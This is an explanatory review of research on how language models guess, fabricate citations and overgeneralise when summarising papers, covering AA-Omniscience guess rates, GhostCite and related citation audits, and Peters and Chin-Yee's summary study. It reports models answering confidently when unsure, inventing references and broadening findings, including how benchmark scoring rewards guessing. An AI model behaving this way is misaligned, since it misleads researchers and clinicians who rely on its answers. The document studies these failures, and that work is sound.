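Claude Opus 5.5 answers more of these questions correctly than either Gemini model but has a lower index than Carbon. About one in five of its definite answers is wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

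GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-best accuracy in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Its guess rate is nine points higher than the 50% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at the same setting. The guess rate of Google's models also rose between Argon and Carbon, but on 1,000 questions Carbon would give about 100 more right answers than Argon and only about 25 more wrong ones.

More thinking doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. Jackson and colleagues found that bigger open models were more accurate, which agrees with Li's results. But the bigger models were not consistently less prone to guessing.

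Other published "hallucination rates" can differ widely, so it's worth checking what they measure. OpenAI announced a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then lowered the figure to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis reports 50% for the same model. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis most likely used different denominators. Errors are a much smaller share of all a model's answers than of the hard questions it failed to answer correctly.

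### Differences between subjects

No model led in every domain in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was best in business, and Grok 4 was best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Some weaker models also had a strong subject. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

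These results help in choosing a model for a subject. They don't show whether models in general know more law than medicine, because the company's domain charts colour each score by comparison with other models in the same domain. The best model in health is green and the worst is red, however hard the health questions are. The charts for version 1.1 work the same way.

Even a table of raw scores would be hard to interpret, because the question-writing system removed questions that models found too easy. If models know much more about Python than about tax, the system would have removed more of the Python questions, making the scores for the two subjects closer than they should be. Ranking the subjects properly would require a sample of questions that hadn't been filtered by difficulty.

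Knowledge of a subject matters even for a model that can search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, gives the example of a model asked about "MCP", which in software usually stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and summarise the wrong material. But a model that knows little can still look things up at the right moment if it reliably notices when it doesn't know something. Jackson and colleagues suggest Claude 4.5 Haiku for this kind of work.

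### Differences between languages and regions

All of AA-Omniscience's questions are in English, and many of their sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation. Since English also dominates the training data, the scores probably overstate what models know about the rest of the world.

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use a fact learned in one language when asked about it in another. The researchers chose Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, wrote questions about them, and put each question to eight models in all 12 languages. The models often failed in the other languages, even when they could answer correctly in the article's language. For example, a model might answer a question about a Hebrew poet correctly in Hebrew but wrongly in English.

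As with the reversal curse, the model has stored the fact, but whether it produces it depends on how the question is asked. A researcher who asks in English about work that exists mainly in Japanese may get a worse answer than the model could have given, and can easily try asking again in Japanese.

Models' accuracy also differs by region, even when every question is in English. In *WorldBench*, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics, such as population and carbon dioxide emissions, for each country. Error rates were 1.5 times as high for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Current models surely make fewer errors, but the gap is what one would expect if people write less about some countries than others. Harder questions can't explain the gap, because the questions were the same for every country.

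### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, traces guessing to both pretraining and what comes after it. The paper begins with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn to spell a word it has seen only once by using rules learned from other words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way.

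For such facts they prove a lower limit on errors. Take all the statements of people's birthdays in the training text, and let *s* be the share that are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then, leaving out some correction terms that are small when there is plenty of data and the model's probabilities fit it well,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s$$

If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

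Facts the model has seen only once help predict its errors because they indicate how many facts it has not seen at all. If a fifth of the birds that a birdwatcher has recorded belong to species recorded only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be a new species. Similarly, many birthdays with a single mention imply many with none. The model will still tend to give a date when asked for one of those.

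Much of what a research paper reports can't be worked out from its title, just as a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. For example, you couldn't tell from the title that a study had 212 participants or that the effect was 8%. The theorem doesn't cover research findings specifically, but the argument seems to carry over.

A finished model could still avoid wrong answers by declining questions it can't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach this because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

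A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points, and declining earns nothing. A model with a probability *q* of being right should answer only if the expected score is above zero:

$$q - k(1-q) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model gains by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. The index in AA-Omniscience has *k* = 1, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is better than half. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, which doesn't seem extreme for a drug dose, the model should answer only when it is over 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks, so that models can adjust how cautious they are. AA-Omniscience does this in part, by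 telling models that declining is better than being wrong, but not by how much.

A sensible model can therefore have quite a high guess rate. For example, out of 1,000 questions, a model might be certain of 500 (and right about them), have a 60% chance on another 300, and have no idea about the last 200. If it answers the first 800, it should get about 680 right and 120 wrong, for a guess rate of 37.5% and an index of 56. If it answers only the 500, its guess rate is zero, but its index falls to 50. So the published guess rates include both pure invention and reasonable bets that turned out wrong, and don't separate them.

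The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also change which model comes out ahead. Jackson and colleagues mention that a future version might take off half a point for a wrong answer. On the late-2026 figures, that would put Claude Opus 5.5 at about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon at about 56, which is too close to call, whereas Carbon leads by six points on the present index. Opus may be more useful to someone who will check every answer anyway, but Carbon is safer for someone who won't.

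Some evidence suggests that grading influences developers. Artificial Analysis combines AA-Omniscience with other tests in its Intelligence Index, a ranking that developers watch closely. Accuracy counts for 10% of the ranking and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%. These weights discourage guessing. Under the formulas, a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% guess rate gains from one more guess only if its chance of being right is above about 59%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher than Google's previous large model on an earlier edition of the ranking, which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent.

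Google's results also show how much a guess rate can change. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed over three times as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which means a rate of roughly 80% or more. Less than a year later, Argon's rate was 4%, though on the revised questions. Grading can't fully explain guess rates, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their newest models' rates range from 4% to well over 50%. Some of that variation must come from choices each company makes in training.

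### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both oppose bluffing. The 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The AA-Omniscience index uses the same order without the hedged answers. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and retired much of its detailed style guidance.

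Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats the matter as part of honesty. It asks Claude to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence should match how likely it is to be right, and to be open about how confident it is. This differs slightly from OpenAI's ranking. A model could satisfy Anthropic's request by answering every question, as long as it honestly marked doubtful answers with "probably" or "I'm not sure".

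AA-Omniscience gives a model little room to hedge, because the instructions ask for just the answer. In an ordinary conversation, Claude Opus 5.5 might well have hedged some of the answers that count against it here. The test therefore can't show how often these models sound certain but are wrong in normal use. But the instructions do invite a model to say that it doesn't know, and according to both documents it should say so when it has little idea of the answer. Guess rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that these models often answer anyway, unless most of their wrong answers were guesses that had a good chance of being right.

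## Which papers models remember

Asking a model for references is a good way to find out which papers it remembers, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) examined the works cited in short literature reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the works it cited, and GPT-4 invented 18%. Later studies have collected many more references, enough to show which papers models recall correctly and when they make papers up.

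### A test in 40 fields of computer science

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for references in 40 fields, from robotics to digital libraries. The researchers requested 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, with web search on or off, and collected about 120 references for each combination of model, field and settings. Some answers didn't follow the required format, so only 331,809 references were usable.

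A program called CiteVerifier then searched for each title in DBLP (an index of computer science), Google Scholar and the open web. It scored the match with the nearest real title from 0 to 1 and rejected anything at or below 0.9, which allows for a difference of one or two words in a long title. Of the references taken from real papers, 0.4% scored that low, compared with 50.3% of the models' references. The researchers checked 400 rejected references by hand and confirmed 392 of the rejections.

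| Model | Released | Fabricated references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.23% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.84% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.52% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 41.86% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 45.84% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.47% |
| ERNIE 4.5 21B | June 2025 | 71.90% |
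| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | April 2025 | 78.64% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 79.98% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.47% |
| Hunyuan A13B | June 2025 | 94.93% |

CiteVerifier compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a real reference. In that respect the rates are too low.

The prompt probably raised them, though. It required exactly the requested number of references, with no apologies and no empty list, so a model that couldn't recall enough real papers had to invent some. It also asked for "realistic and credible" references, which could mean references that merely look right.

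*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models and found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest rate of fabricated references, 56.8%. This small model guessed comparatively rarely on AA-Omniscience, but that test encourages models to abstain rather than guess, and a plain request for references doesn't. GPT-5 mini had the lowest rate, 11.4%. It gave about half as many references as most of the others for the same prompts, so it may have kept to papers it could recall.

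### Differences between fields

On average, the 13 models invented 28.80% of their references in computational linguistics and 80.19% in digital libraries. A model's rate in one field can be far higher than its overall rate. Claude Sonnet 4 invented about a fifth of its references overall but 97.2% of those in digital libraries. Even for DeepSeek, the best model, the rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in "other computer science".

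Models may know computational linguistics well because so much of it is free online, but the comparison between fields has a weakness. Each prompt asked for references related to a representative paper, so a field's rate depends partly on which paper Xu and colleagues chose. Artificial intelligence, which people write about a great deal, had a rate of 57.32%. In that field, all of Grok 4 Fast's references were false, and most of them combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt.

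A model could also produce a short title without remembering any particular work. In the field of digital libraries, for example, the real reference that models gave most often was titled "Digital Libraries".

Differences between disciplines fit the training-data explanation better. Naser measured fabrication rates of 26.6% in natural language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so less of their work appears online.

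### Why recent references are so often false

In GhostCite, 27.61% of references dated 2000 were false, and the rate climbed steadily to 98.75% for 2025. This looks like a sharp decline in what models remember, but the date on an invented reference is also an invention. Let $f(y)$ be the share of all false references that carry the year *y*, and $v(y)$ the share of all real ones. False and real references were about equally common, so

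$$\text{fabrication rate for year } y \approx \frac{f(y)}{f(y) + v(y)}$$

A false reference was nearly 80 times as likely as a real one to be dated 2025. This could be because the model has poor information about recent papers, because it puts recent dates on references it makes up, or both.

Almost any reference the models dated 2025 was bound to be false because of their knowledge cutoffs. The models came out in 2025 or just before, so they could have learned very few papers from that year. The prompt didn't ask for a particular period, but its example papers may have steered models towards recent work. One of the real references they gave most often, 141 times, was an obscure-sounding paper on using language models to generate software tests, which they probably copied from the prompt.

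The cutoff can't explain the rise in earlier years. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about those years in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, journal, year and abstract of 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021, and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had. Nearly all suitable references would have been published well before GPT-4o's training cutoff, but its false references still had later dates than its real ones.

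Between 40% and 50% of the references GPT-4o listed were real, whether the paper it was asked about came from 1999 or 2021. If GPT-4o simply knew newer work less well, its lists for the 2021 papers should have been worse. The similar shares suggest that it tends to date its invented references a few years before the paper it's asked about, whatever that paper's date, though other changes in the literature could have hidden a decline in recall.

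Naser avoided the problem of invented dates by comparing two kinds of request. The ten models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten did worse on recent work, by between 12 and 24 percentage points. Asking for recent papers therefore does increase fabrication, but by far less than the 71-point difference between 2000 and 2025 in GhostCite. Some of the increase may still come from models citing papers dated after their training cutoffs, because "recent" sets no end date.

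### Searching for papers and checking references

Web search made no consistent difference to fabrication in GhostCite, even though it lets a system look up a paper before citing it. The average fabrication rate rose from 52.65% to 54.78% when Xu and colleagues turned on search and step-by-step reasoning together. Nine of the 13 models changed by less than one point, but GPT-5's rate rose from 42.54% to 58.97% and ERNIE's fell by nearly eight points.

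The most likely explanation is that many of the models weren't searching. The researchers turned search on through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, and warn that this may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

Tests with working search have given very different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses that ten systems cited. It counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy. By this measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of addresses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search invented 4.8%. In GhostCite, the same model fabricated 59.26% of its references with search supposedly on. The two figures measure different things, since a working link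 can still lead to the wrong paper, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Some agents in 2026 have written a literature review without fabricating any references.

In GhostCite, models did poorly when asked whether a reference was real. Xu and colleagues took 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit of published papers and showed them to each of the 13 models, one at a time. The models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. They accepted only about 30% of the valid references and rejected about 46% of the invalid ones. Only ERNIE did better than chance, scoring 56% by rejecting almost every reference.

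A score this far below chance suggests that something about the test misled the models. The invalid references had already got past authors and reviewers, so they must have looked convincing. If some of the valid ones were obscure papers that people had to search hard to confirm, they would have looked less convincing than the false ones. The models also had to check the authors, year and venue, so a real paper listed with the wrong year could deserve a "no" even if the answer key counted it as valid. The result is a good reason not to rely on a model's verdict, but it doesn't show that models are generally worse than chance at checking references.

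Asking a model for the references again seems to be a better way to spot invented ones than asking whether they're real. In Naser's test, 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Agreement between models was an even better sign. Only 16.5% of titles from a single model matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those from three or more models. Models tend to repeat papers they remember, while the papers they invent can vary each time. But filtering references this way will also remove real papers that a model barely remembers, which are likely to be the less famous ones.

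### How a model assembles a false reference

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. When asked for recent papers on a method of sorting customers by their past purchases, GPT-4.1 returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. No such paper exists, but each part of the citation is a likely continuation of what comes before it. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real marketing researchers who have published together, the journal it named exists, and the title begins like that of a real paper by three other people ("RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis").

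Models can also mix up famous papers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) includes an example from GPT-4.1. The model cited a 2023 survey by the group that wrote a much-cited paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, but the group never wrote that survey. Two of the group's papers, from 2014 and 2020, have nearly identical titles, and several surveys by other people have similar ones. Niimi suggests that the model blended them.

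Models recall a paper's title more often than its full list of authors. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models generate 108,000 references in computer science and checked each part separately. When the models gave 15 references at a time, they got the authors right in 3% to 13% of cases, depending on the model, and the title right in 11% to 40%. The best model got every part right in 8% of its references. Titles appear wherever people discuss a paper, but full author lists appear mostly in bibliographies.

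Chen and colleagues also found that the first two references in a list were the most accurate, and that accuracy fell as they asked for more. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect of this kind, but their shortest lists had ten references. By the tenth, a model may already have listed the papers it knows best.

Niimi found that GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right more often for papers with more citations. Its accuracy on co-authors and journals improved only from about 1,000 citations. It got the year right no more often for highly cited papers than for others. Niimi thinks the model guesses the year from when people were working on the topic, rather than recalling it.

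The prompt may be a simpler explanation. It asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. Niimi compares four mistaken references with the correct versions. The model dated all four 2023, but the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. The template also put the year before the title and journal, so the model had to fit the rest of the reference to a year it had already written. For example, the volume number it gave for *Communications of the ACM* is the one for 2023, not the real paper's.

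This consistency makes false references hard to spot by eye. A DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to an article, doesn't prove that a reference is real either. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, looked up the DOIs on 33 fabricated references from GPT-4o, and 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

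Many false references are close to real ones. Naser scored each reference out of 100 against its best match in three databases, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything below 80 as fabricated. A reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year scores 60 and fails, though it would pass under GhostCite's rule. Lowering the threshold to 65 cut Claude 4.5 Haiku's fabrication rate from 56.8% to 22.8%. Only 6.0% of the rejected references had no detectable resemblance to any real publication.

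Naser concludes that models mostly distort real papers instead of inventing new ones. That is probably true of the references that just missed the threshold. It's less clear for references with lower scores, because an invented title made of common technical words will resemble some real title by chance in databases this large.

### Famous papers and familiar topics

To measure the effect of fame, Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 were real papers with at least one error, and 17 were fabricated. For the real papers, Niimi used another model to score how similar each reference was to the correct one. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the paper's citation count was 0.75, which means that citations account for 56% of the variation. The fitted curve is

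$$\text{similarity} = \sigma(0.523 \ln C - 2.360)$$

where *C* is the number of citations, σ is an S-shaped function, and Niimi has rescaled similarity to run from 0 to 1. The curve reaches the halfway point at about 90 citations. Above roughly 1,000 citations, Niimi argues, the model reproduces references almost word for word.

Most of the references to highly cited papers contained at least one mistake. Half of the 100 references were for papers with more than about 800 citations, but only 15 in the whole sample were completely correct. The reference to the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation (giving a model documents to answer from), which has 12,218 citations, had the wrong year, journal and last author. The similarity curve rises smoothly, with no sharp change at 1,000 citations, and reaches about 0.80 at 1,248, the threshold in the longer version of the study.

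The sample is also small, with one model, one discipline and five papers per topic. Because GPT-4.1 chose the papers itself, the study can't show how it would describe little-cited papers it didn't recommend. The link between fame and accuracy is believable because it agrees with the larger studies of facts, but 100 references are too few to support a rule such as trusting the model on papers with more than 1,000 citations.

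Linardon and colleagues compared topics within a single discipline. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health, with a general overview and a review of digital treatments for each of three disorders. The disorders were major depression, which is very well known; binge eating disorder, which is less so; and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance, which has had the least research. They asked for at least 20 references in each review, though one had only 17. They searched several databases for all 176 references, and looked through the journals themselves before calling a reference fabricated.

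| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

In total, GPT-4o fabricated 35 references (20%) and made errors in another 64, so 56% had something wrong with them. (The abstract says "nearly two-thirds", and gives 20 of 34 instead of 10 of 34 for the last figure in the table, but the detailed counts don't support either.)

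The difference between depression and the other two disorders is large and appears in both kinds of review. The effect of specialisation is less certain, because asking about digital treatments was associated with more fabrication for binge eating disorder but slightly less for body dysmorphic disorder. There was only one review for each combination of disorder and kind of review, and a model that has invented one reference in a review may be more likely to invent the next, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) also describes differences between ten topics in neurocritical care, but only as a hypothesis for further testing.

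### Newer models

Newer models don't always fabricate less. In Naser's test, the fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o mini to 11.4% for GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 56.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Naser also compared two pairs of related models from the same generation, and the larger model fabricated less in both.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, up to GPT-5.1 from November 2025. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing, removed sentences that contained citations, and had the models write replacements with the same number of references. A database search found 70.5% of GPT-5.1's references and 81.9% of DeepSeek V3.2's. It found only 86.7% of the human authors' references, so some of the models' missing references were probably real papers that the database lacked.

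These models are all older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, so their rates are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. Newer models probably still do better on well-covered topics. In the test by Smith and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, gave much better references on climate change than on rural school dropout.

### When every reference is real

A reader who checks a model's references and deletes the false ones still has a list biased toward highly cited work. In the study by Algaba and colleagues, about 43% of GPT-4o's 274,951 suggestions matched a real work. Of those matches, roughly 90% were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the human authors' own lists.

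To test whether GPT-4o was just picking out the most important references in each paper, Algaba and colleagues compared its real suggestions with an equal number of the paper's own most-cited references. GPT-4o's suggestions were still more cited. An earlier study by the same group, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, found a similar bias in GPT-4.

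The suggestions were otherwise good: they were about as close in subject to the papers as the human authors' references, and fewer of them were the authors' own work. A list of a field's most famous papers may suit someone new to it, but it's much less useful for checking whether a famous result has held up, because replications and corrections are usually newer and less cited. Deleting false references doesn't add those missing papers. If the model invents references when it can't recall more obscure papers, deleting the inventions leaves mainly the famous ones.

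The study by Liu and colleagues suggests that models are especially likely to leave out criticism. They had another model label each citing sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it (for example, by disagreeing or claiming to improve on it), or just mentioning it. Human authors wrote contrasting sentences 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the six models. GPT-5.1 wrote supporting sentences 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the humans. The models replaced 12.5% to 31.1% of the humans' contrasting sentences with supporting ones, while the opposite change happened in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases.

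The papers that human authors cited for contrast were also newer and less famous than those they cited for support, averaging about 322 citations compared with 583. Models are less likely to remember such papers. A summary from memory could therefore cite only real works, describe each of them correctly, and still make a disputed finding look settled.

The models in this test had less information than the authors. They received only the paper's title, the section heading and one sentence on either side of the gap, which often wouldn't show that the author was about to disagree with someone. They might have been more critical if given the whole argument or explicitly asked for conflicting evidence.

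## What is lost when a model summarises a paper it has been given

A model can overgeneralise even when it has been given the paper, for example by turning a result about some patients into a statement about patients in general. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often this happens by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full articles. The newest models in the study, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

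### Three ways to broaden a claim

In a hypothetical trial of 180 adults over 65 with chronic insomnia, 60% of those who took drug X for eight weeks slept better, compared with 40% of those who took a placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of change that would make a summary of such a result broader than the result itself.

A generic statement, such as "Drug X helps older adults with insomnia sleep better", describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it applies to. This example is easy to read and not exactly false, but it leaves out that four in ten people who took the drug didn't sleep better, and that four in ten people on the placebo did. The drug made the difference for about one person in five.

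A summary can also keep a paper's numbers but change the tense. For example, a paper may report that 60% of older volunteers with insomnia slept better during eight weeks on drug X. Changing this to "60% of older adults with insomnia sleep better on drug X" extends the result to older adults in general, including people who are frailer than the volunteers or who take the drug for years.

The last kind of change turns the result into a recommendation, such as "Doctors should offer drug X to older adults with insomnia." To justify that, you'd need to know about side effects, cost and other treatments, which the result doesn't cover.

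Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as generalised if its account of the results contained at least one of these. Two people coded the texts, and a third coded 100 of them without knowing which came from a model. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Peters and Chin-Yee describe only the third coder as blinded, so the other two may have known which summaries a model had written.

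The count of broadened claims includes both trivial and serious cases. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. GPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change to the present tense counts as a broadened claim, though few readers would be worse off for it. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which changes the tense but also turns a correlation into a cause.

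### Results for the ten models

The researchers took 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals and 100 from four journals that cover science more widely, such as *Nature* and *Science*. They used three prompts. The simple one just asked for a summary. The systematic one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

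The table gives the share of summaries of the medical abstracts that counted as generalised. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% did.

| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19% | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | | |
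| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

The most quoted result is that the three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the share of a model's summaries that made a broad claim, minus the 20% of abstracts that already made one. The lowest is for DeepSeek with the simple prompt and the highest is for LLaMA 3.3 with the accuracy prompt. In a sense the figures understate the problem, because only 80 of the abstracts had no broad claim to begin with, and LLaMA 3.3 added one to 73 of those 80.

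Claude did best, but not by as much as the paper's summary of the results implies. Peters and Chin-Yee report that ChatGPT-4.5's summaries were significantly broader than the originals and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were not, but the two models differ by one summary out of 100. Their p-values were 0.047 and 0.064, on either side of the usual cut-off of 0.05, and neither meets the stricter cut-off of 0.025 that Peters and Chin-Yee set because they were running several tests. With the simple prompt, Claude 3.7 raised the share of broad claims from 20% to 40%. Claude 3.5 with the accuracy prompt seems more faithful, with a share of 24%.

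The newer models in the table are mostly worse than the older ones. One explanation the researchers offer is that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, so models learn to write that way.

These results are for medical abstracts, and those for the general science journals are very different. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 already counted as generalised. Subtracting the medical figures from the totals for the four older models leaves 83 to 91 generalised summaries, depending on the model, so these models hardly broadened the general science abstracts at all. The researchers tested the newer models only on medical abstracts.

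Verb tense probably explains most of this difference. Medical journals prefer authors to report results in the past tense, while authors in *Nature* or *Science* more often write "we show that X increases Y". Tense also matters more to the score than the list of three changes suggests. A generic statement is in the present tense by definition, and a recommendation almost always is, so nearly every generalised text has a result in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee's breakdown for the older models supports this, because in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that became generalised equals the number that changed from past to present tense.

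Models did change the tense, and their most common change was from a specific statement to a generic one, so the finding isn't wrong. But 73% is closer to the share of summaries that switched to the present tense than to the share that would mislead a doctor.

### What happened when the researchers asked for accuracy

In this study, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made their summaries worse overall. Across the models, the odds of a generalised summary were 1.9 times as high with the accuracy prompt as with the simple one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate of generalised summaries rose from 46% to 87%. Claude 3.5 was the only model that improved.

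Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a comparison, which they say is untested, with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop. A more mundane explanation is length. A model asked for accuracy may write more sentences, and a single sentence in the present tense is enough for the whole summary to count as generalised. The statistical model adjusts for temperature, prompt and repeated tests but not for length, so this explanation remains possible.

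The researchers also tried only one wording of the instruction to avoid inaccuracies. It didn't tell the model what would count as an inaccuracy, and a model could easily treat "the drug is effective" as an accurate account of a trial in which the drug was effective. A more specific prompt would ask for the population, the dose, the duration and the past tense. Utrecht University's announcement of the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, recommends prompts that enforce the past tense, although the researchers didn't test one.

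### Human summaries and the odds ratio

Human writers exaggerate too, so the researchers also compared the models with experts who had written short summaries of 100 articles on clinical studies for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly broader than the articles, while the experts' were not. The odds ratio for the models against the experts was 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

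The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", and so do most reports of it. An odds ratio isn't a ratio of probabilities, though. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralise, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 0.54, and turning those back into a probability gives 0.54/1.54, which is 35%. In general, with a human rate $p_0$ and an odds ratio $r$, the model's rate is

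$$p_1 = \frac{r\,p_0}{1 - p_0 + r\,p_0}$$

So the models would overgeneralise in about 35% of cases, not 49%, with a confidence interval of 25% to 46%. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of the two rates widens as the human rate rises. If 40% of human summaries overgeneralised, the same odds ratio would imply that 76% of model summaries did, which is less than twice as many.

A more extreme case in the study is LLaMA 3.3, which had an odds ratio of 39 against the medical abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as a tendency to generalise 39 times as strong. But with the simple prompt, 89% of its summaries generalised, compared with 20% of the abstracts, or about four and a half times the share.

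The 4.85 is also an average over a rather narrow group of models. Of the 600 summaries behind it, 400 came from GPT-4 Turbo (100 directly and 300 through ChatGPT), 100 from ChatGPT-4o and 100 from DeepSeek. Converting the published coefficients gives very different odds ratios, about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude.

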